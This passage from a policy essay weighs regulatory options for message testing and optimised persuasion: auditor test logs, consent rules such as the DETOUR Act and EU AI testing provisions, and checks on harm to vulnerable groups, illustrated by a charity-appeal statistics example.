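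Another option is to make senders keep test logs for auditors, recording every version shown to people, the outcome measured, the results and the final choice. In the tobacco case, a log would give regulators the evidence of purpose that they could not find in the article. The EU's political advertising regulation already lets authorities demand documents from sponsors, but only to check compliance with its own rules, which do not restrict testing.

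Logs could also cause harm. Auditors would have to keep them confidential, since other senders could use them to train scorers. Political parties would worry about a government agency holding their test results or their opponents'. A duty to record tests gives dishonest senders a reason to avoid proper tests and use a private scorer instead, though this would make their selection less accurate. A sensible rule would start with the largest advertisers and exempt small charities, for which the paperwork could cost more than the test.

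A third approach is to require consent. US senators first introduced the DETOUR Act in 2019, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have barred platforms with more than 100 million users from running psychological experiments on people without their informed consent. It would also have required these platforms to tell users regularly about experiments meant to increase engagement or sales.

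The EU requires consent for some tests of AI systems. Companies can experiment with manipulative techniques while developing a system, but the European Commission notes that this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The separate rules for such tests require participants' free and informed consent. These rules would usually not apply to a charity that compares emails written by an existing model, because it is not testing a new AI system.

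Requiring consent for every comparison would be odd. The charity would need permission to test two honest appeals by sending each to half its list, even though it may lawfully send either one to everyone. The people who agreed might also differ from those who ignored the request, which would make the test less useful. The case for consent is stronger when an experiment deceives people or could hurt them, as in Zurich, where the accounts used invented personal histories.

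Finally, lawmakers could limit optimisation that works mainly on vulnerable people. Existing rules cover parts of this. Article 5(1)(b) bans harmful exploitation, and the political advertising regulation bans using personal data to target people at least a year below voting age. But a sender can exploit a vulnerable group without targeting it. Suppose one appeal shifts everyone on the charity's list by 1 point. Another frightens readers over 80, a tenth of the list, and shifts them by 8 points, but shifts everyone else by only 0.5. The second appeal has the higher average, 1.25 points, so a scorer that compares only averages will choose it.

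A rule could require large senders to check the winning message's effect on such groups before using it. This check would detect only large differences. If the charity tests each appeal on 1,000 people, about 100 of them will be over 80. With a control group of the same size, the standard error of the estimated effect on those readers is about 5 points, too large to detect even an 8-point effect reliably. Asking people their opinion before they read the appeal would reduce the standard error to about 2 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of that size. The charity would also need to know its readers' ages, so a rule meant to protect older people would require it to collect more data about them.
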